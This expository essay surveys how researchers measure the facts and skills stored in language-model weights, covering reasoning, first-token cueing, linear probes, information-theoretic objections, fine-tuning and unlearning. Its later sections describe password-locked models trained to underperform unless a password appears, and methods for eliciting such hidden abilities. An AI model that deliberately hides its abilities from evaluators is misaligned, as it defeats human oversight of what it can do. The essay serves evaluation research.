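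More varied answers can't be the main explanation for why reasoning helps models that were trained to reason. Variety would increase the number of questions with at least one correct response out of eight, but not the number with seven or eight. Reasoning increased both. The Gemma models had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. With reasoning, they answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently.

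It is harder to rule out that reasoning helps models infer answers rather than recall them. Calderon and colleagues favour recall as the explanation because each question concerns a single fact and reasoning helps mainly with facts that the model encodes. Reasoning also helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

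*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning helps. Writing extra tokens gives the network more computation before it answers. Writing down related facts also makes the right answer easier to recall, just as thinking about where you met someone can help you remember their name. When the model makes up some of these related facts, its final answer is more often wrong.

Reasoning gives better evidence of what the weights store than a hint from the user does, because the model generates the intermediate text itself and nobody has added information about the answer. A reliable answer must therefore come from the weights, though perhaps the model inferred it from other facts stored there. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the hidden knowledge that probes detect may also be facts that a model can recall in a suitable context.

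### Supplying the first token

People who can't quite remember a name often get it when someone tells them the first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent in *On the Tip of the Tongue* on 16 models with published weights, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They asked general-knowledge questions in English, started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer, and let the model continue. They called this first-token cueing.

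The main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, because the cue for a single-token answer is the whole answer. On these longer answers, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of a model's errors. The share was above 40% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't decrease with model size. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, but in every model it corrected more than three answers for each one it made wrong.

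Sok and colleagues checked whether any change to the start of a response would have the same effect. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. In one of those models, a stock phrase that introduces an answer without revealing any of it hardly changed accuracy.

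These controls show that the cue has to be correct, but not that the model had stored the rest of the answer, because a correct cue is also a hint and a wrong one is misleading. Sok and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris.

### How much of the answer comes from the cue

We can use code length to separate what the cue supplies from what the weights supply. Suppose that a model gives the correct first token a probability of 1/64, so that supplying this token as a cue provides log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Suppose also that a similar model, which never encountered the fact, would need 20 bits to encode the whole answer after the same question. If the first model completes the answer with near certainty once it has the cue, the other 14 bits must come from its weights, since both models were given the same question.

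As with memorization, the figure of 20 bits has to come from a comparable model, because some of the savings come from ordinary spelling. After "Leon", a model may continue with "ardo" whatever the question was. In the Olympics example, someone who knows the list of summer host cities needs fewer than 5 bits to identify the answer, and the cue supplies all of them because Paris is the only city on the list that begins with P.

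Sok and colleagues don't report such a sum for each question, but some of their results are relevant. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand. A token that ranks below the top thousand has a probability of less than 1/1,000, so the cue supplied about 10 bits or more. These cues helped least, though we might expect them to help most if cues worked only by giving away information. This suggests that success depends heavily on what the weights already contain.

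The researchers also designed a more careful control. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a city, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's answer as cues. The model had assigned both tokens a low probability of starting the answer, and the researchers matched these probabilities as closely as possible. If a cue only narrowed down the options, it should have had the same effect whether it was right or wrong.

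Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This result is far too consistent to be luck, so the weights often contain something about the answer beyond its type. But the preference is modest, so a successful cue on any single question is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

Reasoning corrected many of the same errors. In 16 attempts with reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat even one right answer as a sign that the model encodes the fact. Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard by keeping reasoning out of their encoding test. Picking the right answer out of 16 attempts also takes up to 4 bits of information, which come from the person who already knows the answer.

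Users can't apply the cue themselves without knowing how the answer begins. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and pick the continuation it rated highest, but accuracy improved little because the model usually rated its own wrong start higher than the correct one.

### Retrieval inside the network

Understanding what happens inside a network when it recalls a fact helps explain why recall sometimes fails. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied successful recall in a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, using questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They recorded the hidden state at the end of the question after each of the model's 36 layers.

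They then tried to separate two kinds of information in that state, which they call routing and content. Routing specifies which fact the question asks for, and content is the fact itself. To isolate the routing for Kenya and China, they took the difference between the hidden states for the two questions and removed the part that tracked the continents. This left a direction in the hidden state that pointed towards one country or the other.

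This direction identified the right country from the first layer onwards, even in new wordings of the question, but changing it in the early layers had no detectable effect on the answer. Changes to it began to affect the answer more than random changes of the same size only at layer 28. The hidden state gradually came to favour the correct continent, doing so for 70% of questions at layer 21, 97% at layer 28 and all of them by layer 33.

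When the researchers reversed the direction at layer 32, so that the state pointed towards China instead of Kenya, the content in the last layer shifted towards the wrong continent, and the answer changed in 15 of 96 cases. Removing the direction weakened the model's preference for the right answer but never changed the answer, and had no reliable effect on the content in the last layer. The direction can therefore steer retrieval, but the experiment doesn't show that retrieval depends on it.

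If retrieval works roughly like this, a network could represent a question correctly and still run out of layers before it finishes retrieving the stored fact. Each extra token of reasoning gives it another pass through all the layers, which might be why reasoning helps. This explanation is speculative. Related tests on Llama and Gemma models gave different patterns, and Wei and colleagues used easy questions that Qwen already answered correctly. These experiments don't show what goes wrong when a model fails to recall a fact it has stored.

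## Reading answers from a model's internal states

Recall tests depend on the model producing the answer. Researchers who have the weights can instead record the hidden states that the model computes while it processes a question, and train a probe to predict from them whether a proposed answer is correct. Sometimes the probe picks the right answer when the model's output doesn't. The weights may contain facts that the model fails to output, or the probe may have got its answers from somewhere else.

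### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher gives a model the question of where Oasis first played, followed by the proposed answer "the Boardwalk", and records the hidden state at the last token in one layer. The state is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a number of its own and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

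probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The researcher does the same for a few thousand other questions and answers, each labeled "correct" or "wrong". A training algorithm then adjusts the probe's numbers, w and b, to make the right labels more probable, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

Researchers test the probe on examples that were not in its training data. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Researchers usually train one probe for each layer and use a separate set of examples to choose the best, because choosing it on the test examples would inflate the result.

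A probe that scores well on one kind of example may not score well on another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements. It reached an AUC of 0.947 on further statements of the same kind, but on real and invented citations it did no better than a probe trained without any labels. It had evidently not found a general signal of truth. A new probe trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.895 on the hardest ones.

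### What a correct reading shows about the weights

A hidden state depends only on the input and the weights. If a probe correctly reads a fact from a hidden state, the information came from the input, the weights or the probe's training. The reading is evidence of knowledge stored in the weights only if we can rule out the input and the probe's training as sources.

The input is easier to check. If the prompt includes the article about Oasis, a probe may well find the Boardwalk in the hidden states even if the weights contain nothing about the band. Hints are harder to exclude than complete answers. For example, the question "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" contains much of its own answer.

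The probe's training data can leak answers in less obvious ways. If it includes the fact that Ann is married to Tom, it also includes the answer to a test question about Tom's wife. In their study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues removed such overlaps, as well as questions that contained the reference answer. They also avoided questions with few possible answers, such as those about capital cities, because a model can often guess the right one.

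The probe only rates club names that the researcher supplies, like the options in a multiple-choice question. If it picks the right club from 16 equally plausible ones, the reading provides 4 bits, and the researcher supplied the rest of the information needed to write down the name.

### An objection from information theory

One objection threatens the whole method. In Shannon's theory, processing can't add information. If T is a label, S is a sentence and f is any fixed computation, then

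I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's hidden states are a fixed computation on the sentence, so the data-processing inequality implies that they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that two different sentences will almost certainly never produce the same hidden states. We could therefore, in principle, recover the sentence from the states, so both contain the same amount of information about the label. On this view, we know that before we train any probe, and we would learn only about language from a perfect probe, not about the model.

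The theorem is correct, but Shannon's measure assumes a reader who knows the true probability of every label for every sentence. Such a reader already knows where Oasis first played and needs the sentence only to see which claim it makes. For other readers, the hidden state can be useful because the weights helped produce it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues reply in *Conditional probing* (2021) that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain version, but is far less useful to anyone without the key. They conclude that probes should measure usable information, or V-information, rather than mutual information.

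The reply works particularly well for facts. A probe with enough labelled examples could learn English grammar, using the hidden states only to identify the words, but however powerful it is, it can't learn where Oasis first played from examples about other bands. If the question contains no hints, that information has to come from the model's weights.

### Checking what the probe contributes

Most methods for separating a probe's contribution from the model's come from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using hidden states from an older language model called ELMo. They then replaced the real labels with a control task, in which each word had a fixed label chosen at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing English doesn't help with this task, so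 a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's label.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity". The small network is hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorizing, so its success is weaker evidence about the hidden states.

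Pimentel and colleagues object that probes should not be penalized for memorizing words, because memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, and comparing its results with those from a simpler input that identifies each word but leaves out its context. The hidden states of the model BERT provided more information about parts of speech than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method scored 74.48% on them, although other tests suggested that the method itself contributed little.

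These disagreements matter less than they seem to. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed that choosing a probe using random labels has nearly the same error as choosing one using simpler inputs. They recommend using either method instead of relying on the probe's score alone.

For factual questions, researchers can shuffle the "correct" and "wrong" labels before training the probe. Its score on new questions should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, answers have probably leaked from the training set into the test set. A probe that passes this check might still be detecting something other than correctness, such as how common a name is.

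Another method counts the bits that the probe takes from its training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a list of hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way to the end of the list. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block,

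total code length = t₁ · log₂ K + the code length of each later block under the probe trained on the blocks before it

Suppose 1,000 statements are each labeled true or false. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for each of the other 900, those labels need about 0.15 bits each, or 137 in all. The total is 237 bits instead of 1,000. A probe that could only memorize would save nothing, because it could not predict new labels better than chance.

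Voita and Titov applied this to the grammar experiment. On the first layer of ELMo, a small neural network probe scored 97.5% with the real labels and 91.9% with random ones, so the two tasks looked similar by accuracy. The code lengths were 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the labels without a probe. The random labels took over five times as many bits to send because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. This method applies Kolmogorov's way of counting the length of a readout procedure to a classifier.

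Conditional probing deals with information that is already available elsewhere. Let B be a baseline, such as the words of the question, and let h be the hidden state. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on both together and another on B with zeros in place of h. They then subtract:

value of the hidden state = performance with (B, h) − performance with (B, 0)

If B included everything visible from outside the model, such as the text of the answer and its output probability, this would directly test for hidden knowledge, because both probes would have the same labelled examples and only one could use the hidden states.

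### Measuring hidden knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For a given question, any scoring method can be used to score a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. If K is 1, they count the model as knowing the answer perfectly under that scoring method. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but they used only one wording in their experiments to save computing time.

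The table gives invented scores for five possible venues of the first Oasis gig.

| Proposed answer | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The Haçienda | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Band on the Wall | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The International | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The Boardwalk (correct) | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| The Roadhouse | 0.005 | 0.10 |

One correct answer and four wrong ones make four pairs. Output probability ranks the Boardwalk above only the Roadhouse, so K is 1/4, or 0.25. The probe's score ranks it above all four wrong answers, so K is 1. The probe gives the Boardwalk a score of only 0.40, but K depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

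Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

The researchers tested three models with published weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions about who someone was married to, which company made a product, which record label represented an artist, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added its most probable one. If the reference answer was missing, as it was for 64% of questions, they added that too. They then used another language model to judge which answers were correct. Using the model's own mistakes makes the test harder than using random names, because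 these are the wrong answers it is most likely to give.

They tried three external scores: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model, when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, would output that it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and not just recognize questions the model usually answers correctly.

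The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. On average, it beat the best external score by 40% in relative terms, as it would if it ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the external score ranked 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to check the answer. Llama's gap was small largely because it was much better at recognizing correct answers this way than at producing them.

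In one question from the study, Gemma had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" both counted as correct, and pairing each with the four wrong answers gave eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of the whole answer put the correct answer above the wrong one in three pairs, compared with five for the checking question and all eight for the probe.

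### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

"Volvo Buses" was not among Gemma's 1,000 samples. On 56% of questions, all of a model's samples were wrong. On about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe rated the right answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it to the list. A random ranking of one right answer and 99 wrong ones would put the right one first 1% of the time.

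A stricter count, which also required the right answer to have an output probability below 1%, gave 7.2%. It is hard to explain so many cases by luck. However, a single labelling mistake can change whether a ranking counts as perfect. The judging model was more than 99% accurate overall, but most answers were plainly wrong and so easy to judge. When it accepted an answer about a manufacturer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

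The way the researchers built the lists could bias the result in either direction. In the probe's training data, the correct answers were the model's most probable ones, while the wrong ones came from sampling that favours unlikely text. A probe that had only learned to prefer probable answers would have ranked an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom, which makes the 9% more impressive. But the correct answers in training also matched the dataset's reference answers exactly, and the answers the researchers added were reference answers too. A probe that had learned to prefer the dataset's way of writing names would therefore have had an unfair advantage. Adding wrong names from the same dataset would be a simple check for this.

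The probe is of some practical use. The model's most probable answer was right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the sample that the probe rated highest raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the right answer, the probe's choices would have been right 32.0% of the time. Achieving this larger gain would require a way to get the right answer into the samples.

### Whether the external scores had a fair chance

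The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the experiment tested it against only three. How much this matters depends on what information an external score may use. A model computes each token's log probability as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, minus a constant that all the tokens share. Because there are far more tokens than numbers in the state, someone with the full output distribution and the output layer's weights can usually solve for the state.

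A classifier trained on the full distribution could then do anything that a linear probe on the last layer can, so only earlier layers could contain hidden knowledge in the strict sense. Gekhman and colleagues showed that three natural ways of using the output probabilities miss information that a simple probe can find.

The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used none. Those questions concerned other facts, so they couldn't have supplied the answers, but the probe could have learned from them how to weigh the evidence. A classifier trained to combine the three external scores might have learned this too.

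Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made a fairer comparison on an older model, GPT-2 XL. They used labelled examples both to train a probe and to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuned model was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe on a set of science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on a set of factual claims, but 1.7 points less accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions. Much of the usual advantage of probes may therefore come from labelled data, though fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts.

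### Calibration and misplaced thresholds

Liu and colleagues also asked why probes and outputs disagree. One popular explanation was that the model encodes the truth but outputs something else. They tested this explanation on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by looking at the confidence of the probe and the output in each case.

In two of the three datasets, the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong on only a few questions. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe had low confidence. The probes were much better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often their answers were right. In other cases, the probe and the output did well on different questions. Averaging their predictions was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which would be odd if the probe were reading knowledge that is missing from the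 output.

Better calibration explains ranking results such as the 40% gap less well than it explains the results in the older models. If a model is equally overconfident about every answer, correcting this changes the scores but not their order, so K stays the same. Correcting errors that differ from one answer to another can change K. For example, the probability of a whole answer tends to be low for long or unusual names, whether or not they are correct. Asking the model to check an answer largely avoids this problem, and the probe still beat that method.

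*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) traces a similar gap to a single number. The study gave small Qwen3 models 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The right answer was no for half of them. The smallest model answered yes every time, so its answers gave no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

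The probabilities behind those answers were much more informative. "Yes" was always more probable than "no", but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. The table compares the models' answers with rankings based on this margin and with a probe.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of the answers | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
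| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's threshold for a yes was too low. Raising the required margin increased its accuracy from 50% to 81.0% without using the hidden states. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it shifted the margins so that the original threshold worked. The largest model did worse than the middle one mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

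Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. The part that only the probe could find was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest. This is good evidence that researchers should check the output probabilities before calling knowledge hidden. But unlike the ranking experiment, this test required the models to work out the answers from premises in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about stored facts. A misplaced threshold also can't explain a difference in K, since moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the answers.

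### Easy questions and hard ones

Many studies use a probe to predict whether a model is about to answer a question correctly, but a probe can do this well just by recognizing which questions are easy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved these predictions by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, and made them slightly worse for obscure questions. According to the paper, we shouldn't expect more, because whether an answer is correct depends partly on the world, and nothing requires the model to represent correctness. A refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must represent it in some form.

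*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on those of another model processing the same question. If the first model's states contain special information about what it can recall, they should predict its success better than the other model's states do. Across all questions, the other model's states usually predicted it about as well. But the models were either both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions, so predicting one model's success was nearly the same as predicting the other's.

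Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This is consistent with each model having stored a somewhat different set of facts. The advantage for facts grew in the later layers, as it might if the network retrieves a fact gradually.

The ranking experiment largely avoids the problem of easy questions because it compares answers to the same question, which all benefit equally if the question is easy. But the answers themselves can still contain clues to whether they are correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions instead of answering yes or no, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. These models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could recognize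 as wrong without a probe. Short names offer fewer such clues.

Knowing which facts appeared in the models' training data would also help. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes research on model knowledge for rarely checking this. If a probe ranked the right answers just as high for facts missing from that data, its rankings would have to come from clues or good guesses.

### Information that is readable but unused

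A hidden state may contain information that has no effect on the model's output, much as tree rings hold a record of past droughts that a scientist can read but the tree doesn't use. Liu and colleagues point out that, conversely, a model may use information that a particular probe fails to find. A linear probe, for example, can miss anything that the network represents in a more complicated form.

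A successful probe may also have found a different feature from the one the researcher had in mind. In the logic experiment, a probe reached an AUC of 0.962 with the full prompt. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing for the conclusion to follow from, a probe still reached 0.817. Much of the apparent signal of validity was therefore a signal of how plausible the sentence sounded. When the false conclusions used the same words but swapped their roles in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe did depend on the premises for these examples.

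To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes. They can add a multiple of the probe's direction, the list of numbers w, to a hidden state while the model is running. They can also remove the part of the state that lies along that direction, or replace the state with one from another prompt. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Oasis first played at the Haçienda, and pushes the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with correct answers. If the model switches from no to yes, and pushes of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the probe's direction can influence the answer.

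A model can show one of the two kinds of evidence without the other. For example, a probe of an early layer might identify which country a question is about, even though changing that information in that layer doesn't affect the answer.

Interventions also need careful interpretation. A large push along a direction may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a change in the answer shows that the direction can steer the model, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Removing a direction may leave the answer unchanged because the network represents the same information along other directions too. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the model depends on the information. A researcher should first train a new probe on the altered states. If the new probe can still read the answer, the removal was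 incomplete, and the model's unchanged behavior is little evidence that it doesn't depend on the information.

The probe in the ranking experiment read the hidden states without altering them, so its results are evidence that the weights contain information about the right answers, but they don't show whether the models use it. That question is crucial for a philosopher who thinks that a belief has to guide behaviour, but it matters less to someone who wants to protect a private phone number. Even if the model never uses the number, anyone who has the weights and a list of likely numbers can train a probe and use it to test each one.

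## Whether fine-tuning reveals information or teaches it

A probe leaves a model's weights unchanged. Another method is to fine-tune the model on some questions and test whether it then answers other questions better, which it often does. Either the original weights already held those answers and training made the model more likely to output them, or the training supplied the answers. In the second case, the training was a fink, meaning that it created the disposition it was supposed to detect.

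### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's default performance and its performance under the best known readout procedure. For example, moving the smallest Qwen3 model's threshold in the logic experiment raised its score from 50% to 81%, so its gap was at least 31 percentage points. If someone finds a better procedure, the gap will grow without any change to the weights.

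Whether an evaluator finds a hidden ability can depend heavily on the method used. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without it. According to an online summary of the paper, fine-tuning was most effective, putting worked examples in the prompt and supplying the start of the answer were moderately successful, and adding a chosen direction to the hidden states was ineffective. An evaluator who tried only that last method would have reported little or no hidden ability, even though the researchers had trained every model to hide some.

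Fine-tuning is therefore an obvious way to find out what a model can do, but it can also add a lot of new information to the model.

### Counting the bits in the training labels

Suppose a model answers about 25% of a set of four-option questions correctly, which is what guessing would produce. A researcher fine-tunes it on the correct answers to 200 of the questions, and it then answers 90% of 1,000 others correctly. Did the fine-tuning supply the answers to those other questions?

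For someone with no information, each answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to specify, or 2,000 bits in all. With the fine-tuned model, we can use a code that gives a probability of 0.9 to the option the model picks and 1/30 to each of the others. A correct pick then costs 0.15 bits and a wrong one 4.91, so the average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.91 ≈ 0.63 bits per question

The 1,000 answers now take about 630 bits to write down, so the fine-tuned model supplies about 1,370 bits about them. The 200 training labels take 2 bits each, so they could supply at most 400 bits. At least 970 bits must have come from somewhere else, most obviously the original weights.

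This argument assumes that only the labels gave the model new information during training. If the researcher also trained the model on the text of the questions or explanations of the answers, that text could carry thousands of bits, and some of it might answer the held-out questions.

It also assumes that nobody could guess the answers from the questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scored 46% on a widely used set of biology questions. By the same arithmetic, that rule supplies about 150 bits per 1,000 questions, and a model might learn it from a handful of examples. The rule alone can't account for 1,370 bits, but a model may combine several such clues. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a stricter set, leaving out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

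The answers must also be unrelated to each other. If all the questions were additions, a short program could produce all 1,000 answers, so together they would contain far fewer than 2,000 bits. A model that learned to add from the 200 examples would get the rest right, and we would wrongly conclude that its original weights had held 970 bits about the answers.

A single example can sometimes settle which rule applies, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, then sees a four-option question with its correct answer, which fits only one of the rules. The answer takes 2 bits to write down, but seeing the example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. Such examples must be rare, because a four-option label can't remove more than 2 bits on average, but one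 may be enough for the learner to get every later question right.

The accounting therefore works best for unrelated facts. Knowing where 200 bands played their first gigs is almost no help in predicting where another 1,000 did.

### Skills that take few bits to bring out

For a skill, we can instead ask how much someone has to add to a model before it performs well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the information a model contains about a task as

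length of the shortest program that reaches a given score without the model − length of the shortest program that reaches it with the model

This method is Kolmogorov's subtraction with a target score in place of an exact text. Researchers tested three pretrained models on school mathematics problems. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs consisted mostly of a prompt with a few examples, which the researchers had compressed using the model itself.

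Nobody has a 545-byte program that can read and solve such problems without a language model, so the weights must supply most of the skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't say how many bits the weights supply, because they have no good estimate of the length of the shortest program that works without the model, and only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one that works with it. They also don't count the software libraries that the programs use.

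Another method is to limit how much training can change the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. That seems far too little for a broad skill, but it is enough for 48 phone numbers. So a small change to the weights is good evidence that training didn't teach a whole skill, though it could still have taught a particular fact.

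Donoway and colleagues measure the contribution of the training data. They encode each training label using the model as it was just before it trained on that label, much as Voita and Titov did with probes. They then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost under the finished model:

excess description length = code length of the n training labels − n × average code length of a new label under the final model

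Suppose each yes-or-no label takes 1 bit to encode for the first 10 examples, and 0.1 bits once the model has learned the task. Encoding 100 labels then takes 10 + 9 = 19 bits. Subtracting the 10 bits they would take at 0.1 bits each leaves 9 bits. If the model needed 1,000 examples to learn the task, the result would be 900 bits. Random labels give a result of about zero, because memorizing them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

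*Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a model to perform equally well from scratch. Sometimes a single example was enough. But a model can also learn some new skills from very few examples, such as picking the longest option, so a low bit count is evidence of existing knowledge only when the skill is complicated.

### Models locked with a password

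To test how reliably fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models they know have such abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built some for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having an ability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. If the task is translating French words, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary. An ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that works.

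The researchers trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining errors in code. Since the password brought out the strong performance, the researchers knew that the ability was in the weights, so they could attribute any failure to restore it without the password to the fine-tuning.

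For tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. A single solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability was almost certainly already in the model. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Restoring one ability also tended to restore others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

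Fine-tuning was less successful when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many examples they had. When the task was explaining errors in code, even models trained on good examples fell far short of that performance. They had reached that performance through a different kind of training, which rewarded better explanations, and probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

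Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors, but it worked less well for mathematics, where the locked models initially produced few correct solutions to reward. These failures would matter most if a model's hidden abilities exceeded those of the people writing the examples and its visible answers were too poor to reward.

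One objection is that the locks were unusually easy to undo because the researchers had added them by fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's abilities very little and that more fine-tuning can revive a suppressed ability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some very small models that were locked from the start. These needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. The researchers didn't test locks designed to resist fine-tuning.

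### Unlearning, and facts that come back

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular information or abilities from a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ask whether it removes facts or only makes them harder to access. They define removal using Shannon's mutual information. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, removal means that

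I(U(θ); Y) = 0

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had given that year, a model that had truly unlearned the date would have the same weights either way, apart from random variation in training.

The main test used Llama 3 8B and facts it had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major 20th-century events. The researchers applied unlearning to 785 facts, retrained the model on multiple-choice questions about 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had only suppressed the facts, retraining on some of them might also bring back the rest.

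The test depends on choosing independent facts, so that the training labels give no information about the test answers. Counting bits can't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model those answers, because the 628 training labels could carry up to 1,256 bits and the 157 test answers need at most 314. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on the birth years of invented people, which it had never learned. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out people, compared with 25% for guessing. They had picked the best result from several training settings, so luck may explain part of the difference.

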